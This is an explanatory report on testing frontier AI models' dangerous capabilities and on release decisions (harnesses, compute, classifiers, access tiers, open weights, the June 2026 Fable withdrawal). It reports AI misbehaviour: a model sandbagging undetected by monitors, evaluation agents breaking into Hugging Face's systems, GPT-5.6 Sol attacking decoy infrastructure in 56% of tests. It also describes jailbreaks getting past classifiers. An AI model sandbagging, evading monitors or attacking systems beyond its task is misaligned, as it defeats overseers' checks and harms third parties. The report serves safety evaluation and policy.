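The gain was 12.8 points for Sol and 11.2 for Astra, so a margin in points based on the older model would have worked well. But a tester who assumed that three more attempts would again remove 29% of the failures would have predicted a 91.5% success rate for Astra. Its actual failure rate was less than a tenth of the 8.5% implied by that forecast.

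Improvements that depend on private data are harder still to forecast. Goemans and colleagues note that even their current size is difficult to establish.

A margin only has to last until the next test if the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. Testing more often therefore allows a smaller margin, but the tests can be less thorough. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because its teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It also required a new assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold.

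### What could an actor with given resources elicit?

Goemans and colleagues call the absolute ceiling on capability "an increasingly elusive target". They say developers increasingly ask a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The actor's money and time determine which harnesses and inference budgets the test has to cover.

Money spent on developing a harness can't be spent on attempting the task. Someone with $1,000 could spend about half of it on having a model write a better harness, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the other half on attempts. An actor who can wait a year can also use any harness that other people publish in the meantime.

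This approach ties the test to a specific threat, but someone has to choose the actor. Anthropic says it focuses on teams that would be realistic threats, which is sensible but requires guessing about people who hide their plans. A government might also have secret data that no developer can include in a test. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities to build such tests, although the results would be hard to apply to other kinds of data.

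Ruling out rare successes can be very expensive when each attempt is a long run. Suppose an attacker can afford N independent attempts at a task. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below 1/N, a tester needs about 3N attempts without a single success. The tester has to spend about three times as much as the attacker for each harness. Even then, an attacker whose chance per attempt is just under 1/N would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts.

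AISI's long cyber-range runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 each. An attacker with $1 million could afford nearly 11,800 such runs, so the tester would need about 35,000, at a cost of $3 million. This may overstate what the test has to cover, because real attackers often can't repeat an attack thousands of times without someone noticing.

Measuring each stage of a task separately takes fewer runs than testing the whole task. If a task has three stages and the system completes each 10% of the time, it should complete the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. A few hundred runs of each stage would be enough for a rough estimate. But the calculation assumes that a system that has passed one stage is no more likely than usual to pass the next, and this may be false if the same skill helps with all three.

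A tester can stop when new harness designs no longer raise the score, but no one can try every possible harness, so someone else may still find a better one. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers share their elicitation methods with one another and with outside testers, and retest released models when new techniques appear on public leaderboards. They concede that even these steps may not reveal every capability that users will eventually elicit from a model.

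A model can also spoil the measurement by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. This weakens the case for trusting a low score, though it doesn't show that Astra underperformed in its ordinary danger tests. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored.

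Trying to measure a model's maximum cyber capability can be dangerous too, because the test combines a model that doesn't refuse, powerful tools and a long run. During an evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later built tests with decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Testers can isolate such models from the internet, but a model that relies on online information may then score below its maximum capability.

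When the evidence is unclear, a developer has to decide whether to treat a model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has done so when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed one, even without direct evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it warned that this conclusion was becoming harder to reach with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

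## Release decisions when others can add harness and compute

A developer that tests a model before release has to guess what harnesses other people will build for it and how much compute they will buy. If the developer guesses too low, it can correct the mistake after some forms of release, but not after publishing the weights.

### Who controls each input after release

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, let customers use it on servers the developer controls (hosted access), vary the level of hosted access by customer, or publish the weights.

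| | Weights | Harness | Inference compute | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| Hosted access | Developer | Users, within the host's limits | Users pay, and the host can set a cap | Yes |
| Hosted access in tiers | Developer | Users, with looser limits for approved ones | Users pay, and caps can differ by tier | Yes, one tier at a time |
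| Open weights | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone who can pay for it | No |

Internal use gives the developer the most control but can produce the most capable system, because staff may have the best harness, a very large budget and a version of the model that never refuses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, not while working for a customer.

With hosted access, users often write their own harness, but every call to the model still passes through the host's software. The complete system therefore includes some harness that the user can't remove. The host can use it to withhold tools, limit reasoning effort, block certain topics or close an account.

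Price alone does little to limit a determined user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A run of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's simulated cyberattacks, would cost between $800 and $4,000 before any discount for repeated input. Customers can also pay double for a mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast.

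### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. When Anthropic launched version 5 on June 9, 2026, it offered Fable to everyone and Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. A training-compute threshold can't distinguish the two because they have the same weights and therefore the same training compute.

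The main difference is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. In the notation v(w, h, c), the host replaces w for that request. On flagged topics, someone who can't get past the classifiers is therefore limited to what Opus 4.8 can do, whatever harness or compute they add.

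If the classifiers missed 1% of harmful requests at random, an attacker who needs one answer would get it after about 100 requests on average. An attack with 20 steps would take about 2,000 requests. The classifiers would block about 1,980 of them, which would give the host a good chance of noticing. Classifiers are therefore better at stopping long attacks than at withholding a single fact.

A jailbreak changes this calculation, because a wording that reliably gets past the classifiers can work at every step. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates jailbreaks by what they unblock. Minor ones unblock probably harmless requests that the classifiers stop only as a precaution, narrow harmful ones unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class. Anthropic thinks no model can be completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it also looks for them after release.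 It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

A host can also loosen its safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

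Both statements can be true. If 990 of every 1,000 blocked requests were harmless, Anthropic could let 550 of the harmless ones through and still stop the 10 harmful ones. But the number of blocks doesn't show whether it did that. Outsiders would need a separate test to find out how many harmful requests get through.

Anthropic has also added levels of access between the general public and its closest partners. In October, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers for security professionals, with fewer blocks than the general products. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

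Access tiers fit well with danger tests that measure what an actor with given resources could do, because the host can test what the people likely to be in each tier could achieve with that tier's access. A hospital's security team needs to find flaws in its own systems, and blocking that work for everyone would leave the flaws in place. The weak point is identity, because a criminal who steals an approved researcher's password gets that researcher's access limit until somebody notices. Higher tiers therefore need closer monitoring as well as stricter checks at the start.

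### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone the same day.

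| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The government issues its directive, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

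If an attacker can swap Fable's weights for Haiku's and get the same result, Fable's weights made no marginal contribution to that result. This argument holds for this demonstration, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome of its tests. It doesn't show what else the same technique might have unblocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

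Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The cost was more false alarms during ordinary coding. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
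- how little skill and how few retries it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily people can find it

The first criterion measures marginal contribution against today's freely available tools, and the Amazon finding would score low on it. But as open models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower each year even if the damage it allows stays the same. Comparing each new model only to the last one has the same problem.

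Critics objected mainly to the process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. But it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models under a clear legal process.

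The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law controls goods and technology that go to foreigners, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether using a model on someone else's servers counts as such a transfer. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

The US government has since moved towards reviewing models before release. In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government reportedly finished a voluntary framework for such models in August but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name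 only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that the public doesn't know which models it covers. A developer therefore can't tell from published rules which harness or compute budget the government will use to judge a model.

The episode shows that a host can withdraw a model quickly, but that withdrawal is a blunt measure. The directive concerned foreigners, but it also cut off American users, including security teams using the models for defence. It also could not take back code or other output that users had already saved.

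### Open weights

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, no government could have ended access to it in an evening. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that open-weight models can't be recalled and that users can bypass their built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking. Users with a private copy could also leave out the classifiers that separate Fable from Mythos, because those classifiers run on the host's servers.

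In the earlier invented example, the new weights scored 30 in the old harness and 60 in the new one, with the danger line at 50. If the new harness appears six months after release, a host can block the dangerous requests or withdraw the model. A developer that has made the weights public can do neither, so the safety margin in its pre-release test has to cover every harness and budget that people will use while the model remains useful, not just those that appear before the next test.

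Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to account for some of what others might add to the model. In a study of worst-case risks, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. They used reinforcement learning with a web browser for biology, and had the model practise hacking exercises as an agent in a coding environment for cybersecurity. The trained versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High capability level in both areas. gpt-oss seemed slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but didn't advance the open-weight frontier much overall. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release it.

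OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is much stronger evidence than a test of the model as published, because it varies the weights and the tools together. Few attackers could match OpenAI's experience with reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning was probably close to the best anyone could do at the time. But OpenAI could test only the harnesses available in 2025, and people have since been free to run gpt-oss in better ones. Comparing each release with other open models also lets danger build up in small steps, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

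Open weights also have benefits. Özcan and colleagues credit them with enabling research and broadening access. Many of the experiments that switch off parts of a harness used open-weight models, which researchers can run in any software without a company's permission. An organisation with its own copy also can't lose access overnight the way Fable's users did.

Once a model's weights are public, risk can be controlled only by other means. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Goemans and colleagues add measures that make society harder to damage, whatever model an attacker uses. For example, a US government plan requires federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders carefully. Such screening works equally well whether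 the person ordering used a new model, an old model in a new harness or no AI.

### Does costly inference make open weights safer?

Ord argues that if performance depends more on inference compute, published or stolen weights matter less. Forethought published an early version of this argument in a February 2025 essay. Suppose training stays at about the same scale but each task takes a hundred times more compute. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for all the inference. With the same number of chips, the thief can also do only a hundredth as many tasks as with an equally capable model that doesn't need the extra compute. The same applies to anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

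How much a thief saves depends on the number of tasks. If training costs T, each task costs i, and the thief wants to do N tasks, free weights save this share of the total cost of building and using the model:

share saved = T / (T + N × i)

Suppose training a model costs $100 million. For a company that runs a billion tasks at $1 each, free weights save 9% of the total cost. If inference becomes a hundred times more expensive, free weights save the company only 0.1%. But someone who wants ten answers would pay only $1,000 for inference at the higher price, so free weights save that person nearly the whole cost.

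Ord added this exception in the October 2025 version. An actor who needs only a few tasks done, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, can afford a lot of inference compute on each, so more models can reach the necessary level. Ord also concludes more cautiously in that version that inference makes weights "somewhat" less important.

Goemans and colleagues emphasise the same mechanism but reach a more worrying conclusion. Much current safety policy depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones, because closed models are easier to safeguard. If extra inference compute lets a smaller open model approach a stronger closed one, an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak the closed model.

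The two claims can both be true of the same model because they hold different things fixed. Ord compares two models with the same capability, and the one that needs far more inference to reach it is indeed less useful to a thief. Goemans and colleagues consider a single set of published weights, which becomes more dangerous as people learn to use more inference with it.

Which effect matters more depends on the threat:

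| Condition | Costly inference lowers the risk from open weights | Costly inference raises the risk from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Many, such as running a service or a mass fraud | Few, such as one weapon design or one break-in |
| Shape of the curve | The open model levels off below the dangerous level | It is still improving at budgets an attacker can afford |
| Checking answers | The attacker can't tell good answers from bad ones | Each attempt shows whether it worked |
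| Access to chips | Scarce or closely monitored | Easy to rent or already owned |

For catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity, the right-hand column seems more important. An attacker may need only one success and can usually tell whether a break-in worked. A long run also costs far less than training a model. The case is weaker in biology, where checking a design may take months of laboratory work. Ord's argument is stronger for commercial theft, because a rival would want to serve millions of customers.

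Open models also limit how much a host's safeguards can achieve. Suppose an attacker would score 85 with a closed model without safeguards and 30 with them, while the best open model scores 45. The attacker will use the open model, so the safeguards lower the attacker's best score from 85 to 45, not to 30. If better use of inference raises the open model's score to 60, the same safeguards lower the attacker's best score by 25 points instead of 40.

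### When a harness leaks

Companies guard their weights closely, but harnesses can leak too. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues mention this leak in arguing that securing a harness may matter as much as securing the weights, though people discuss it far less.

The danger from a leaked harness may depend on how closely the harness is tied to one model. If it works well only with one company's model, a thief needs both to get the full performance. If it works with any model, one leak can make many models more capable at once, including open models whose developers never tested them with that harness.

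The invented scores from the Shapley example illustrate the first case. The old system scored 10. The new harness alone raised the score to 15, the new weights alone to 30, and both together to 60. Stealing the harness therefore gains a thief 5 points without the new weights, but 30 points with them. A company that suspects someone has copied its weights should guard its harness more carefully.

*MemoHarness* provides evidence for the second case, since a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved the performance of all six other models. A good specialised harness can also cut costs, by a hundredfold in the strongest cases that Gundlach and colleagues report. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so a leak of such a harness would save about as much as two years of falling prices.

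The Claude Code leak was probably less serious than that. Anybody could already use Claude Code, and Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in it. Its lead over other harnesses was usually small, and METR found no significant advantage over a very simple loop even with a Claude model. The leaked code would have helped competitors understand and adapt it, but it gave attackers little performance they couldn't already get. A leak of a private harness built to find software flaws would be more worrying, because nobody outside the company would have had its benefits before.

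Gundlach and colleagues suggest making a harness depend on tools or services available only inside the company, so that a copy won't work properly elsewhere. This protects against straightforward copying, but less so against someone who reads the code for its ideas and has a model write a replacement, which may cost only a few hundred dollars.

### When to test a released model again

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers learn when a released model needs retesting by watching code-sharing sites, research papers, social media and benchmark leaderboards, and by exchanging information about threats with other organisations. Deciding which discoveries justify an expensive new test is harder than watching these sources.

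One way to decide is to look at what has changed since the last test:

| What has changed | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A new or leaked harness greatly improves scores on related tasks | Dangerous abilities, in that harness |
| Inference compute | Prices fall, or a new method makes longer runs useful | Dangerous abilities, at the budget an attacker can now afford |
| Weights | Someone publishes a fine-tuned version | Dangerous abilities of that version |
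| Safeguards | The host loosens its classifiers, or someone finds a jailbreak | How many harmful requests get through |
| Access | The host opens a new tier or plans to publish the weights | Whether earlier tests covered the people who will gain access |

Anthropic has committed to part of the fourth row. After a significant jailbreak, it will tell the US government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. For a jailbreak in the most severe category, it promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the jailbreak's severity. Its commitments to the government cover the first two rows less fully, where a model becomes more capable without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

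The closer a model is to the danger line, the smaller the change that should trigger a new test. If the line is 50 and the model last scored 20, a harness that adds 5 points on similar tasks can wait for the next scheduled test. If it last scored 44, the same harness needs attention immediately. For inference compute, the developer can work out the trigger in advance. If a model scores 42 with the tokens an attacker can afford and gains 6 points from each tenfold increase in tokens, one tenfold fall in price would bring it to 48 and a second would take it over the line. The developer should test again well before the second fall.

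To limit the cost, a developer could first run a small set of tasks in the new harness and repeat the full test only if the score rises clearly. But the small set can't detect small changes. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.2, so a rise of 5 points could easily be due to chance. If a model is close to the threshold, the developer should therefore skip the small set and run the full test.

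The developer of a hosted model can respond to a bad result by tightening its classifiers, limiting access to fewer users or withdrawing the model, but none of these steps affects the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. A new test of an open-weight model is still worth doing, because software companies can use the results to decide which flaws to fix first, DNA suppliers can learn which orders to watch for, and the developer gets better evidence for deciding whether to publish its next model.
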